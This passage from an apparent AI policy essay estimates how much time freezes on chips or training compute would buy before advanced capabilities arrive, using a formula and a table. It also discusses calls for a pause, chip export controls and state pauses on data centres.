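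An agreement therefore has to last, or also slow the underlying inputs. Lifland thinks alignment will take many years and that the United States' lead over China is much too short for a domestic slowdown to provide that time. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development to allow time to negotiate an international agreement. Until then, he would rather cap companies' research compute than block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

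### How much time limits on chips could buy

A limit on chip production directly limits how much hardware accumulates. When governments lift it, developers still have to wait for new chips, so progress can't speed up immediately. Algorithms that need more compute might accumulate in the meantime, but developers could use them only as the chips arrived.

Software would keep improving under such a limit. If H is the yearly growth in training compute and A is the yearly growth in software efficiency, freezing training compute multiplies the wait for a capability by

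1 + log H / log A

The table applies this to a capability that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, with training compute otherwise growing fivefold a year.

| Software improvement per year | Wait with ordinary hardware growth | Wait with training compute frozen | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 6 times | 2 years | 3.9 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 3 years | 1.2 years |
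| 3 times, but at eight times the pace because of automated research | 8 months | 9.4 months | 1.4 months |

The last row uses Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate for the initial speed-up from automated research on a fixed stock of chips. If that estimate is right, a freeze that begins once AI is doing the research gains very little time. The first three rows may be too pessimistic, because a shortage of compute for experiments could slow software progress too. If software improved only 1.5-fold a year after the freeze, the wait would be 17 years.

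The table also assumes that governments limit the training runs themselves. If they only stopped the production of new chips, a developer could keep increasing its share of existing chips. Raising that share from about 0.5% today to 10% would allow a training run 20 times as large, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary growth in training compute.

Existing proposals are narrower than a worldwide freeze. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. These restrictions could preserve the United States' lead and so give American companies more room to slow down, but they don't limit how many chips those companies buy. Cleanview counts nine American states whose governors or governors-elect have promised or imposed a pause on data centres. Those states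 hold 41 percent of the country's planned capacity, but most of the pledges affect projects that haven't started, so the 58 gigawatts already under construction would largely go ahead.
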